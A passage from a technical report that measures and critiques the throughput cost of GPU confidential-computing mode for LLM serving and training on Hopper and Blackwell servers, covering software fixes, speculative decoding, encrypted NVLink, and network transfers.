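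The stalls also waste energy. On Qwen3-8B at 64 concurrent requests, the GPU was busy 74% of the time in normal mode and 57% in confidential mode. Its power draw fell by 21%, from 687 to 543 watts, but throughput fell by 39%, so each token took about 29% more energy. Asad and Grunseid, however, conclude that confidential mode does not increase energy use.

### What the software fixes recover

The simplest fix is to turn off asynchronous scheduling, which takes one option when vLLM starts. No copy then has to run alongside other work. Yin and Wang tested this on Qwen3.6-27B with 128 concurrent requests. The normal server generated 4,522 tokens per second with its default settings. The confidential server generated 3,550 by default and 4,104 with the option, so the fix closed 57% of the gap:

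(4,104 − 3,550) ÷ (4,522 − 3,550) = 0.57

The confidential server was still 9% slower than the normal server with its default settings. Nearly all of that slowdown comes from giving up overlap, because the normal server also slowed to 4,153 tokens per second when it used the same option.

For the mixture-of-experts Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the paper reports that the option recovered about 80% of the penalty, measured as the gap between confidential and normal servers that both run without overlap. But an operator who switches to confidential mode gives up a normal server with overlap, which generated 5,282 tokens per second. The option raised confidential throughput from 3,981 to 4,296 tokens per second, which closes only 24% of the gap to that server and leaves a 19% loss.

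The option also stops helping at high load. In a separate series of runs on Qwen3.6-27B, it closed 22% of the gap at 128 concurrent requests and none of it at 512.

A second fix keeps the overlap by having the serving program collect tokens in a worker thread instead of the main thread. In confidential mode, the worker still has to wait for the copy, but the main thread can prepare the next step in the meantime. Yin and Wang's version adds about 30 lines to vLLM. At 512 concurrent requests, it raised confidential throughput from 5,026 to 5,518 tokens per second, compared with 6,020 on the normal server, which reduced the loss from 17% to 8%. At 128 concurrent requests, the loss fell from 22% to 15%.

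According to the paper's abstract, the worker thread recovers up to 92% of the loss, but these figures give only 49%. The 92% may come from the patched server's throughput, which reached 92% of normal. Yin and Wang call this B300 result "qualified" because they measured it in one set of runs and had to return the hardware before they could repeat it. On the H200, the same idea raised throughput by 6–7% at 64 to 512 concurrent requests, which supports the method but doesn't confirm how much it recovers on Blackwell.

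Yin and Wang consider the scheduling option the better-established fix because it helped in all three kinds of workload they tested. The 57% figure, however, comes from one model at one load.

The largest recovery came from a patched version of SGLang. Asad and Grunseid combined CUDA graphs for the whole decode step with three changes:

- A worker thread collects the new tokens.
- The program stops requesting pinned memory.
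- The autotuner, which times several versions of a kernel and keeps the fastest, reads a different clock on the GPU, because the unreliable event timers could lead it to choose a slow version.

With these changes, Qwen2.5-72B showed differences of −0.2% to 0.6% at 1 to 32 concurrent requests, which is indistinguishable from no loss. Those runs all used 1,024-token prompts and 256-token answers. Across ten other combinations of prompt and answer length, the median loss was 1.2% and the worst was 6.5%.

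Asad and Grunseid present this as a fall from 35–39% to under 1%, but the higher figures come from Qwen3-8B. They give no unpatched result for the 72-billion-weight model, which probably lost less to begin with because its steps are longer. Their stronger evidence is that the worker thread cut the time per token in confidential mode from 8.68 to 5.63 ms, about the same as in normal mode. They do not name the model for that measurement, but the times are close to those for Qwen3-8B.

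Verma and Drean, at another firm, similarly found that serving programs adapted for confidential mode, such as NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM, added as little as 1% to the time per token on Blackwell. Both TensorRT-LLM and NVIDIA's patched version of SGLang use a worker thread to collect tokens. These results cast doubt on Yin and Wang's view that recovering most of the remaining loss would require graphs that span several steps, or new hardware. Their patched vLLM may have other inefficiencies that the SGLang patches remove.

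In June 2026, Asad and Grunseid wrote that the worker thread was not yet standard in downloadable serving programs. An operator who turns on confidential mode without checking for the thread should expect the speed losses that occur without it.

### Why speculative decoding loses more

Speculative decoding speeds up generation by having a small draft model propose the next few tokens, which the large model then checks in one pass. When the guesses are good, the server produces several tokens in little more than the time of one. Verma and Drean found that turning it on raised the overhead on a single confidential Blackwell GPU from 21–26% to about 70%. The 21–26% range fits their results for unpatched vLLM, but they do not name the model or serving program for this comparison.

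They attribute this to extra round trips between CPU and GPU. The CPU has to start the draft model, start the large model's check of the draft's guesses, and find out which guesses were accepted. Each exchange can add a blocked copy or a slow launch. The draft model's kernels are also short, so they leave little time to hide a delay.

Speculative decoding can triple the percentage slowdown from confidential mode, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a normal step takes 9 ms and confidential mode adds 2.1 ms, or 23%. With speculative decoding, a round takes 12 ms and produces three tokens, but it needs four blocked exchanges instead of one, so confidential mode adds 8.4 ms, or 70%.

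In this example, speculative decoding is still worth using. It cuts the time per token in confidential mode from 11.1 to 6.8 ms, a speed-up of 1.6 times, although the normal server gains 2.25 times. If Verma and Drean's percentages refer to time per token, the break-even point is:

minimum speed-up in normal mode = 1.70 ÷ 1.26 to 1.70 ÷ 1.21 ≈ 1.35 to 1.40

An operator whose normal server gains less than that from speculative decoding should turn it off in confidential mode.

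Yin and Wang also tested GLM-4.7-Flash with speculative decoding, in which the model itself proposes several tokens at a time. It lost 23–59% of its speed in confidential mode. The loss was largest with a single request in progress, when any fixed delay has the most effect, so it is not clear how much of the slowdown came from speculation.

Neither team reports results for speculative decoding on a patched server. A worker thread might help less with speculative decoding, because the serving program often needs the list of accepted tokens before it can plan the next round.

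### The main results side by side

All losses in this table are relative to a normal server. Where a source published only a percentage, the table repeats it.

| GPU | Source | Software | Model | Load | Throughput loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | Zhu and colleagues | vLLM 0.5.4 | Llama-3.1-8B | 1 request | 6.9% |
| H100 | Zhu and colleagues | vLLM 0.5.4 | Llama-3.1-70B, 4-bit | 1 request | None measurable |
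| H100 | Biderman and colleagues | Not named | 3B model | Average, batches of 1–128 | 22% |
| H100 | Biderman and colleagues | Not named | 32B model | Average, batches of 1–128 | 0.3% |
| H100 | Wang and colleagues | Not named | Mistral-7B | 100 requests | 14% |
| H100 | Wang and colleagues | Not named | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 40 requests | 17% |
| H200 | Yin and Wang | vLLM 0.22.1, default | Qwen3.6-27B | Not stated | 11% |
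| B300 | Yin and Wang | vLLM, default | GPT-OSS-120B | 1.19 requests per second | 1.1% |
| B300 | Yin and Wang | vLLM, default | Gemma-4-31B | 128 requests | 14% |
| B300 | Yin and Wang | vLLM, default | Qwen3.6-27B | 128 requests | 21–26% |
| B300 | Yin and Wang | vLLM, default | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Not stated | 25% |
| B300 | Yin and Wang | vLLM, default | Gemma-4-26B-A4B | Not stated | 28% |
| B300 | Yin and Wang | vLLM, asynchronous scheduling off | Qwen3.6-27B | 128 requests | 9% |
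| B300 | Yin and Wang | vLLM, worker thread (provisional) | Qwen3.6-27B | 512 requests | 8% |
| B300 | Verma and Drean | vLLM 0.22.0, unpatched | Gemma 4 31B | 8 requests, short / long prompts | 22% / 11% |
| B200 | Asad and Grunseid | vLLM 0.22, default | Qwen3.5-9B | 8 requests | 33% |
| B200 | Asad and Grunseid | SGLang 0.5.13, overlap on | Qwen3-8B | 16–64 requests | 34–39% |
| B200 | Asad and Grunseid | SGLang 0.5.13, overlap off | Nemotron-3-Super-120B | 16–64 requests | 1.7–2.8% |
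| B200 | Asad and Grunseid | SGLang, patched | Qwen2.5-72B, 4-bit | 1–32 requests | Under 1% |

Blackwell lost more speed than Hopper when Yin and Wang ran the same model on both. With vLLM's default settings, Qwen3.6-27B lost 11% on the H200 and at least 13% on the B300, where most losses were above 20%.

### Who ran the tests, and how reliable they are

Most of these figures come from firms with a commercial interest in the results, since Phala, Tinfoil and Confidential.ai all sell confidential computing. Phala's staff ran the B300 tests and led the 2024 Hopper study, which had a co-author and a grant from the GPU rental network io.net. The academic results from Chrapek and colleagues and from Biderman and colleagues cover only Hopper, so the Blackwell figures have no comparable independent check.

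That interest shows in which results the firms emphasize. Phala's *TEE is Really Fast on Nvidia Blackwell* (2026), a blog post about Yin and Wang's paper, leads with matrix multiplication running at nearly full speed, while the paper's summary gives serving losses of 13–27%. NVIDIA, which sells the chips, published a post the same day with a headline figure of 98% of normal performance. Its results, for a model too large for one GPU, include throughput losses of up to 7.5%.

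These firms benefit from high figures as well as low ones, because a large loss on standard software followed by a large recovery advertises their engineering. The cleanest check would be for an outside team to run one model on one GPU, with and without the patches, in both normal and confidential mode, and publish all four results.

Few of the tests include repeated runs:

- Wang and colleagues averaged three trials at each concurrency level.
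- Yin and Wang's B300 results are single runs, and they advise readers to rely only on the large effects.
- Verma and Drean generally ran each inference test once per mode.
- Asad and Grunseid give no repeat count for their single-GPU tests. Their single runs on several GPUs varied by about two percentage points, so a loss of 1% on one GPU may not differ from zero.

An early run by Asad and Grunseid showed a 16% loss on a workload that in fact lost 2%, because previous programs had left the GPU in a faulty state. They restarted the machine before every run they published.

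The B200 and H200 tests compare a confidential virtual machine with an ordinary one, so they don't measure any slowdown from virtualization itself. A lab that now runs its models directly on the hardware would have that slowdown on top of the measured loss.

All the serving tests used open models, not a frontier lab's own closed model. Verma and Drean mention measuring Llama inference with Meta on Hopper servers, but they publish no separate figures for it. A lab that has written its own serving program can't read its loss from the table, because the loss depends heavily on whether that program stops to wait for each blocked copy.

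## What does it cost to split a model across GPUs with encrypted links?

A lab's strongest model is too large for one GPU, so it normally runs on a group of GPUs that exchange data for every token. In published tests of such groups on Blackwell, confidential mode reduced throughput by less than 8% when the software had the right patches and answers were about 1,000 tokens or longer. The loss rose to about 14% with 256-token answers, and to between 30% and 57% with unpatched software.

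The usual way to divide a large model within one server is tensor parallelism, which cuts each layer's weight matrices into slices and gives each GPU one slice. Each GPU multiplies the same input by its own slice to produce a partial result. Every GPU needs the sum of these partial results before it can continue, so an operation called an all-reduce adds them and gives every GPU the total. Verma and Drean note that the all-reduce runs twice in every layer, once after the attention block and once after the block that follows it.

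A common version arranges the GPUs in a ring:

1. Each of the *N* GPUs divides its partial result into *N* pieces.
2. It sends one piece to its neighbour, which adds its own values and passes the sum on. After *N* − 1 rounds, each GPU holds one finished piece of the total.
3. The GPUs pass the finished pieces around the ring for another *N* − 1 rounds, until all of them have the whole result.

data sent by each GPU = 2 × (*N* − 1) ÷ *N* × size of the partial result

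With four GPUs, this takes 6 rounds, and each GPU sends 1.5 times the size of its partial result. With eight, it takes 14 rounds, and each GPU sends 1.75 times that size. Splitting the model across more GPUs therefore requires more rounds and more traffic per token.

Message size depends on the phase. In a hypothetical model with 60 layers that represents each token as 8,192 two-byte numbers, one token contributes 16 KB to each all-reduce. A decode step for 32 requests needs 120 all-reduces of about half a megabyte each. Prefill for an 8,192-token prompt also needs 120, but each involves about 134 MB. A fixed delay on every all-reduce would therefore mostly slow decode, while a loss of bandwidth would mostly slow prefill.

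### From Hopper's open links to Blackwell's encrypted ones

Hopper's multi-GPU mode, Protected PCIe, encrypts only the PCIe connection between the CPU and the GPUs. When NVIDIA released the mode, it said it had removed NVLink encryption to improve performance. As of August 2025, NVIDIA supported the mode only when one virtual machine received the whole server, including the four switches that connect the GPUs (NVIDIA, 2025).

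The same notes describe a problem for long-running servers. Encrypted copies use up the cipher's counter values, and Protected PCIe cannot replace its keys while it is running. If the values run out, transfers fail and the application crashes, so the operator has to restart the virtual machine from time to time.

An SL5 facility could not use this mode. The draft by Thiergart and colleagues places the weights in "weight enclaves", which are isolated networks inside a single building, and requires the accelerators there to encrypt everything they send over chip-to-chip links, explicitly including NVLink. The encryption is meant to stop an attacker from reading signals off the physical connections, which remains a risk even when one lab is the server's only user.

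Blackwell can satisfy it because its links have their own encryption circuits. According to a reply in the NVIDIA developer forum thread *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, these circuits run at close to the full speed of the link. The feature is recent. NVIDIA's August 2025 notes covered only single-GPU confidential mode on Blackwell, but a forum user later reported eight B200s working with a newer driver.

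Encrypted links also let tenants share a server. On the B300 server that Yin and Wang tested, setting up or removing a tenant's group of GPUs takes 10 to 20 seconds. In a confidential group of two, one GPU copied data to the other at 510 GB/s, about 45 times as fast as a single program could copy data from the CPU. They did not compare this speed with the speed in normal mode. Although the hardware can divide a server's GPUs among tenants, NVIDIA's confidential containers require all of them to be assigned to one virtual machine, according to the company's *Supported Platforms* page.

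A model that needs more than eight Blackwell GPUs has to extend beyond the encrypted group. The rack-scale Rubin system would raise that limit. NVIDIA promises "near-unencrypted performance" for Rubin on its *Confidential AI Solutions* page, which gives no figures.

### What happens to the links

*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* reports tests of the links between four B200s, and Verma and Drean ran similar tests on B300 and H200 servers.

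| Test | GPU | NVLink encrypted? | Effect of confidential mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies by the GPU's copy hardware | B200 | Yes | 11–12% less bandwidth |
| Copies by the GPU's cores | B200 | Yes | 18% less bandwidth |
| All-reduce | B200 | Yes | 185 to 156 GB/s, 16% less |
| All-to-all | B200 | Yes | 149 to 130 GB/s, 13% less |
| Small write to another GPU | B200 | Yes | 3.7 to 14.5 µs, about 4 times slower |
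| Large transfers | B300 | Yes | 11% less bandwidth |
| Small exchanges | B300 | Yes | 10–15 µs added |
| Large transfers | H200 | No | 6% less bandwidth |
| Small exchanges | H200 | No | 9–13 µs added |

In an all-to-all exchange, each GPU sends different data to every other GPU. Expert parallelism uses this exchange to send tokens to the GPUs that hold the right experts. Asad and Grunseid report a loss of about 10% for both kinds of group exchange, but the speeds they list work out to losses of 16% and 13%.

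Blackwell servers also lose NVIDIA's NVLink SHARP, which in normal mode lets the switches between the GPUs do the adding in an all-reduce. Each GPU sends its partial result to a switch once, and the switch computes the total and sends it to all of them. This saves bandwidth and leaves the GPU cores free for other work. Programs use NVLink SHARP through a feature called multicast.

A switch can only add numbers it can read. Blackwell's confidential mode treats the switches as untrusted and sends only encrypted data through them, so NVIDIA disables multicast. NCCL, NVIDIA's library for communication between GPUs, then falls back to passing data from GPU to GPU in a ring or a tree, and the GPUs do the additions themselves.

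Losing multicast can also slow code that barely depends on it. SGLang can merge the all-reduce and the small calculation after it into one kernel, which is written to use multicast memory. Without that memory, the server would have to use separate, slower kernels, so NVIDIA wrote a patch that gives the merged kernel ordinary shared GPU memory instead. Verma and Drean advise operators to rewrite other kernels in the same way. Multicast matters little for all-to-all exchanges, because the switch has nothing to add up.

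NVIDIA's August 2025 release notes list the multicast commands as unsupported on Hopper in Protected PCIe mode, and in its *Secure AI Operations Guide*, published later that year, NVIDIA (2025) says that they return an error. These documents contradict Verma and Drean, who say that Hopper keeps multicast in confidential mode because its switches belong to the trusted area, and who count this among the reasons why Blackwell loses more speed. If neither generation can use multicast, its absence cannot explain the difference between them. No published test isolates how much losing multicast slows inference.

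### Three tests of whole servers

Three firms have published throughput figures for large models on Blackwell servers, and all three sell confidential computing products. The models are all mixture-of-experts designs. Qwen3.5-397B uses 17 billion of its 397 billion weights for each token, and MiniMax-M2.7 uses 6 billion of its 229 billion. Kimi K2.6 is an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

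| | NVIDIA | Asad and Grunseid | Verma and Drean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Qwen3.5-397B | MiniMax-M2.7 | Kimi K2.6 |
| Server | B300 | B200 | B300 |
| Software | SGLang, patched | SGLang, patched | vLLM, unpatched |
| Layout | Not stated | TP8, and TP4 for comparison | TP8 |
| Requests at once | 4–256 | 1–128 | 1–32 |
| Throughput loss | 1.0–7.5% | About 3% at TP8, 1.5% at TP4; 14% for short answers | 30–48% |

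NVIDIA tested requests with two prompt lengths, all with 1,024-token answers. With 1,024-token prompts, the performance loss ranged from 2.0% to 7.5% and averaged 4.9%. With 8,192-token prompts, it ranged from 1.0% to 3.6% and averaged 2.8%. The average loss over all 14 results was 3.9%, so the post's headline figure of 98% of normal performance describes the better cases.

The result may understate the overhead for two reasons. The normal server ran without SGLang's symmetric-memory option, which can speed up exchanges between GPUs, so a lab that uses it might see a larger slowdown. The post also lists time to first token among the measurements but gives no values for it. Other tests suggest that much of the remaining overhead arises during prefill, which time to first token includes.

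Asad and Grunseid measured MiniMax-M2.7 more thoroughly than any other large model. They ran one typical case (1,024-token prompts, 2,048-token answers and 32 concurrent requests) five times per mode in each of two sessions. The median losses at TP8 were 3.6% and 2.8%. Most of their other figures come from single runs.

Kimi K2.6 lost far more on unpatched vLLM, between 30% and 57% of its throughput across two comparisons. In the first comparison, with one request and short prompts, time per token rose by 118% and the server kept 52% of its normal decode throughput. With 32 requests and long prompts, time per token rose by 49% and the server kept 70%. In the second comparison, for which Verma and Drean give no prompt lengths, the same TP8 layout kept 46% of its throughput with one request, 43% with four and 68% with 128.

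Software probably explains most of the gap between Kimi and the other two models. Unpatched vLLM stops to collect each batch of tokens, as it does on a single GPU, and kernel launches have a higher overhead in multi-GPU mode. The effect of load supports this explanation. Kimi's loss shrank as the server handled more requests, as it would with a fixed delay per step. On the patched server, MiniMax's loss grew with load:

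| Concurrent requests | Normal (tokens per second) | Confidential (tokens per second) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 173 | 177 | None |
| 8 | 892 | 896 | None |
| 16 | 1,703 | 1,644 | 3.4% |
| 64 | 4,170 | 3,943 | 5.4% |
| 128 | 6,042 | 5,717 | 5.4% |

The patches seem to remove the fixed delay and leave a slowdown that depends on the amount of work. An operator who tests only a lightly loaded server would overestimate the slowdown for unpatched software and underestimate it for patched software. This comparison is between different models and serving programs, so settling the matter would require published results from running Kimi K2.6 on the same server with and without the patches.

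The 14% loss comes from varying the length of MiniMax's answers. When a server always has the same number of requests in progress, the average time per request follows from its throughput:

time per request = concurrency × answer length ÷ throughput

Applying this to Asad and Grunseid's results for 32 concurrent requests with 1,024-token prompts gives:

| Answer length | Normal | Confidential | Added time | Throughput loss |
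|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 tokens | 4.8 s | 5.6 s | 0.8 s | 14% |
| 512 tokens | 7.1 s | 7.9 s | 0.8 s | 10% |
| 1,024 tokens | 12.8 s | 13.8 s | 1.0 s | 7% |
| 2,048 tokens (repeated runs) | 25.4 s | 26.1–26.3 s | 0.7–0.9 s | 3–4% |

Confidential mode adds a little under a second to each request, however long the answer is. That delay must come mainly from reading the prompts, since a delay in decode would grow with every token generated. Because the delay is roughly fixed, the percentage lost depends heavily on the workload. An agent that writes long chains of reasoning would lose a few percent, while a classifier that reads a page and answers in a sentence could lose 14% or more.

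### Fewer GPUs per copy, and other ways to divide a model

Splitting a model across fewer GPUs requires fewer exchanges, so it should lose less throughput. MiniMax lost 1.5% at TP4, about half its loss at TP8. Kimi K2.6 on unpatched vLLM also lost less at TP4, keeping 59% of normal throughput with one request, compared with 46% at TP8, and 73% with 128 requests, compared with 68% at TP8.

For MiniMax, the narrower split has a much larger advantage that has little to do with encryption. In confidential mode, four GPUs generated 2,420 tokens per second for 32 requests, and eight GPUs generated only 3–4% more. An operator with eight GPUs could therefore run two copies of the model:

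two TP4 copies with 32 requests each: 2 × 2,420 = 4,840 tokens per second

one TP8 copy with 64 requests: 3,943 tokens per second

The two copies produce 23% more in confidential mode, compared with 18% more by the same calculation in normal mode, so confidential mode slightly strengthens an existing reason to split a model across fewer GPUs. A lab can do this only if the model fits on those GPUs with enough memory left for KV caches. A model with several trillion weights may need all eight.

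Engineers can also avoid tensor parallelism in the attention blocks, where each token draws on the text before it. In data-parallel attention, each GPU keeps a full copy of the attention weights and handles its own share of the requests, so these blocks need no all-reduce. Expert parallelism then spreads the experts over the GPUs, which send tokens to one another as needed. Asad and Grunseid compared the two approaches on patched SGLang, with 32 concurrent requests and 256-token answers. The added times below follow from their throughput figures:

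| Prompt length | With tensor parallelism: loss | Added time per request | Without tensor parallelism: loss | Added time per request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 tokens | 9.0% | 0.7 s | 11.1% | 1.2 s |
| 8,000 tokens | 12.6% | 1.3 s | 8.3% | 1.1 s |
| 16,000 tokens | 11.4% | 1.5 s | 2.2% | 0.5 s |
| 32,000 tokens | 14.5% | 3.1 s | 1.9% | 0.8 s |

With tensor parallelism, the added time rises with prompt length because each extra token adds data to every attention all-reduce. Without tensor parallelism, the added time stays at roughly a second, even as longer prompts make requests take longer. Asad and Grunseid conclude that confidential servers with long contexts should use data and expert parallelism.

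The advice is plausible, but the test changed the model and the number of GPUs along with the layout. The tensor-parallel figures come from MiniMax-M2.7 on four GPUs, with attention split two ways, and the others come from Qwen3.5-397B on eight. Qwen also took more than twice as long as MiniMax on each 32,000-token request in normal mode, so any fixed delay would add a smaller percentage to its time.

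Another of their results fits the advice badly. MiniMax at TP8, a much wider split, showed no loss on 32,000-token prompts with 16 concurrent requests and 2,048-token answers. Longer answers make the delay a smaller share of the total time, but not small enough to explain this. With half as many requests sharing the GPUs, a delay like the one in the table would be about 1.5 seconds on a 28-second request, or 5%. The TP8 server also used settings that were switched off in the four-GPU test, including CUDA graphs for prefill. Some of the 9–14.5% may therefore come from slow kernel launches during prefill rather than the links.

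Pipeline parallelism gives each GPU a block of consecutive layers, so the GPUs exchange data only where one block ends and the next begins. Asad and Grunseid say this adds almost no overhead in confidential mode, but they don't report testing that claim.

### Encryption, or a fixed delay for each exchange?

The two firms that tested encrypted links between GPUs disagree about why the links slow a model down. Asad and Grunseid attribute the slowdown to encrypting every byte. By their account, it depends on the share of time the server spends exchanging data, and software can reduce it only by sending less. Verma and Drean found that bandwidth barely drops but each exchange takes a fixed 10–15 µs longer. They attribute this delay to NVIDIA's firmware, which prepares every operation between GPUs.

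The H200 results support Verma and Drean on small messages. Hopper's links are unencrypted in this mode, yet exchanges take 9–13 µs longer there too. Asad and Grunseid measured an increase within the same range, 10.8 µs, in their own test of small writes on the B200. Encryption is therefore unlikely to cause most of that delay. It may not cause all the lost bandwidth either, since the H200 lost 6% without it.

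How much each effect matters depends on the size of the message. For the hypothetical 60-layer model, using the all-reduce speeds measured on the B200:

| | Decode step, 32 requests | Prefill of 8,192 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Size of each exchange | 0.5 MB | 134 MB |
| Time added by a fixed delay of 10–15 µs | 1.2–1.8 ms | 1.2–1.8 ms |
| Time added by lower bandwidth | 0.06 ms | 16 ms |

The fixed delay would add more time than the loss of bandwidth in exchanges smaller than about 10 to 15 MB, or 600 to 900 tokens processed together, and less time in larger ones.

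The MiniMax tests suggest that good software can avoid the fixed delay. With one request at TP8, the normal server took 5.8 ms per token. If MiniMax needs about 120 exchanges per token, a 10 µs delay on each would add at least a fifth to that time, but the confidential server was as fast as the normal one. The patched SGLang used its own all-reduce instead of NCCL and ran it inside CUDA graphs. The 10–15 µs delay is close to the 12 µs that confidential mode adds to a kernel launch, so it may arise when the CPU starts each exchange separately. Verma and Drean expect the delay to be hard to remove in software, but that may be too pessimistic.

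Per-byte encryption cannot account for all of the remaining slowdown either. An all-reduce takes 19% longer at 156 GB/s than at 185 GB/s, and MiniMax requests with 256-token answers took 17% longer in confidential mode. Slower links could explain all of that 17% only if the GPUs spent about 90% of their time exchanging data, which is hard to believe when more than half of the request is decode. The missing multicast shortcut and slow launches during prefill are the most likely causes of the rest.

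Asad and Grunseid also report that where the patched confidential server was slower, its GPUs were busy for more of the time, and they attribute the extra busy time to encryption. But a GPU also counts as busy while a kernel waits for data from other GPUs, so any slow exchange would produce the same reading.

On present evidence, encryption causes only part of the loss from splitting a model across GPUs with encrypted links, and the total loss is small for long answers. This matters for an SL5 facility because the draft standard requires encryption. The facility would have to accept the part caused by encryption until faster hardware arrived, but engineers can still work on the rest.

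### Training

A lab that automates its research will also train and fine-tune models on protected servers. Training is slower in confidential mode too, by an amount that differs between the two firms that measured it:

| Source | Server | Job | Throughput loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asad and Grunseid | 8 × B200 | 43B mixture-of-experts model, expert parallelism | 10% |
| Asad and Grunseid | 8 × B200 | 41B dense model, TP8, 16-bit numbers | 12% |
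| Asad and Grunseid | 8 × B200 | The same model, 8-bit numbers | 19% |
| Verma and Drean | 8 × H200 | Gemma 4 31B, all weights | 18% |
| Verma and Drean | 8 × B300 | Llama 3.3 70B, all weights | 21% |
| Verma and Drean | 8 × B300 | Llama 3.3 70B, LoRA | 30% |
| Verma and Drean | 8 × H200 | Gemma 4 31B, LoRA | 32% |

Asad and Grunseid summarise the added time per training step as 10–13%, but that range covers only the 16-bit and expert-parallel jobs. Steps in the 8-bit job took 24% longer. They attribute this to 8-bit arithmetic shortening the step, so that the exchanges take up more of it. Their measurements contradict this, because in normal mode the 8-bit step was longer than the 16-bit step, at 14.5 seconds compared with 13.95.

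LoRA fine-tunes a model by training a small set of added weights and leaving the model's own weights unchanged. Each step involves less arithmetic than in full fine-tuning but nearly as much coordination, so the same delays take up a larger share of the time. The amount of work per step may also help explain why the two firms' results differ. Asad and Grunseid's dense model had steps of about 14 seconds, long enough to hide many small delays. Verma and Drean ran standard fine-tuning recipes, once in each mode, and do not report how long a step took.

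The H200 runs lost 18% and 32% of their training performance over unencrypted links, so encrypted exchanges between GPUs cannot explain those losses, although Asad and Grunseid attribute the whole training loss to them. Launches, copies from the CPU and the fixed delay on each exchange must have caused the H200 losses, and they probably contribute on Blackwell as well.

*Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (2025), an earlier study, found far larger slowdowns. Training steps on four GPUs took 8.68 times as long on average, and 41.6 times as long for GPT-2-XL, a small language model by current standards. In data-parallel training, every GPU holds a full copy of the model and works on different examples. After each step, the GPUs combine their gradients, the corrections to the weights, in an all-reduce. The GPUs in this study had to encrypt and verify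 every message at both ends in every round of the ring. Sending many small messages added to the overhead, and combining them into larger ones cut the slowdown for GPT-2-XL to 3.03 times.

Those figures do not carry over to a current server, because the GPUs exchanged their data over a much slower path. *GPU Confidential Computing*, a personal blog post, attempts a rough reconstruction, in which the gradients travel through the CPU's software encryption at about 4 GB/s. With four GPUs and a billion weights at two bytes each, every GPU has to send 3 GB per step:

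through the CPU: 3 GB ÷ 4 GB/s = 0.75 s

over encrypted NVLink: 3 GB ÷ 510 GB/s ≈ 0.006 s

The second line uses the speed Yin and Wang measured between two B300s. Hopper's Protected PCIe mode also keeps this traffic on NVLink. Verma and Drean could find only one multi-GPU Hopper paper, probably this study, and they say it relied on emulated drivers.

A collapse on that scale is still possible if NVLink fails to start. When Yin and Wang disabled NVLink on a confidential B300 server, NCCL switched to an ordinary network connection and ran at about 10 MB/s. Operators should check that the links are up before loading a model.

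## What is lost when data leaves the server or a model has to be loaded?

Most benchmarks of confidential mode test one server with the model already in GPU memory. NVIDIA's 98% figure, for example, covers steady-state inference. A large fleet also sends data between servers, moves saved conversations in and out of GPU memory, and loads weights whenever a server starts. Confidential mode can slow these operations far more than it slows token generation. Better software recovers much of the loss inside a server, but nobody appears to have published a measurement of the loss between servers.

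### Direct network transfers

Servers in an AI cluster normally exchange data by remote direct memory access (RDMA), in which network cards read and write memory without involving the CPU. GPUDirect RDMA extends this to GPUs. According to NVIDIA's *GPUDirect RDMA and GPUDirect Storage*, it gives network devices direct access to GPU memory, bypassing the CPU's memory.

Confidential mode blocks GPUDirect RDMA because the network card sits outside the trusted area, so the GPU has to keep it out of protected memory, just as it does the host. NVIDIA's August 2025 release notes list GPUDirect RDMA as incompatible with confidential computing on both Hopper and Blackwell, and do not include it in a separate list of features that a later release might enable. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (June 2026) reports the same restriction on a B200 system.

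Data therefore has to travel from GPU to CPU, across the network to the other CPU, and from there to the other GPU. The design implies these steps:

1. The sending GPU encrypts the data and copies it into the bounce buffer.
2. The CPU decrypts it into the confidential virtual machine's private memory.
3. The CPU encrypts it again for the network and puts it in shared memory, where the network card can reach it.
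4. The card sends it, and the receiving server repeats the steps in reverse.

Some ordinary servers also send GPU data through the CPU. *A Photonic-CXL Memory Appliance for Scalable KV Cache Management in LLM Inference* (2026) describes early systems that did so in six hops, staging the data in pinned memory. A confidential server must also encrypt the data, and Asad and Grunseid point out that it cannot use pinned memory to speed up the copies.

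The detour through the CPU is much slower than the network. A 400-gigabit network card can carry 50 GB/s, while one B200 in confidential mode exchanged about 10 GB/s with its CPU. Asad and Grunseid also report that copies to the GPU ran at only 3.5 GB/s in confidential mode, against 51.6 GB/s in normal mode. They give the 3.5 GB/s figure alongside their tests of four GPUs and do not explain why it differs from the 10 GB/s.

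### Prefill and decode on separate machines

Many operators run prefill and decode on separate groups of GPUs. Prefill needs arithmetic and decode needs memory bandwidth, so separating them lets the operator choose hardware for each phase and expand each group independently. The prefill machine then has to send every request's KV cache to a decode machine, usually by RDMA.

This transfer can be slow even without encryption. *An Optical KV Cache Network for Disaggregated LLM Serving* (2026) analyses a week of production data from one Alibaba application, in which the transfer typically took 1.10 times as long as the prefill. Agents are especially affected because when a tool returns a result, prefill processes only the new tokens, but the server often has to move the cache for the whole conversation.

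*Composable CXL Memory as a Kubernetes-Native Shared Memory for LLM Serving* (2026) found that the transfer took only a small fraction of the time to first token. The test used first-time requests with no saved cache, so the GPUs had to process each prompt in full. A fleet of research agents has long contexts and frequent tool results, so it would be closer to the agent case.

No end-to-end measurement of split prefill and decode in confidential mode appears to exist. Asad and Grunseid left transfers between servers out of their tests, and Yin and Wang left RDMA for future work. A rough estimate is possible from the optical-network paper, in which moving the cache added 67 ms to the time to first token for a typical agent turn. The model was Llama-3.1-70B on ordinary H100s, and each GPU had half of a 400-gigabit link, or 25 GB/s. If none of the transfer overlapped with prefill:

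data per GPU: 0.067 s × 25 GB/s ≈ 1.7 GB

one CPU–GPU copy at 10 GB/s: 1.7 ÷ 10 ≈ 0.17 s

one CPU–GPU copy at 3.5 GB/s: 1.7 ÷ 3.5 ≈ 0.48 s

The data is copied this way once at each end. The two copies would add roughly 0.2 to 0.5 seconds per turn if the server overlaps them and as much as a second if it does not, excluding the CPU's work on network encryption. This delay would be minor for an agent that then writes for 20 seconds. The larger risk is that bulk copies delay the small copies that decode needs at every step, which would slow every other request on the machine.

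A lab could avoid the network by assigning some GPUs in a server to prefill and the others to decode. At the 510 GB/s that Yin and Wang measured between two confidential B300s, transferring 1.7 GB would take about 3 ms. Each group would need its own copy of the weights, so this works only for models that fit on part of a server. Running both phases on the same GPUs avoids the transfer but loses the efficiency of separating them.

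The problem is harder when a model is too large for one server. If the lab splits each layer across servers, the GPUs have to send partial results through the detour at every layer for every token.

### Moving saved conversations back to the GPU

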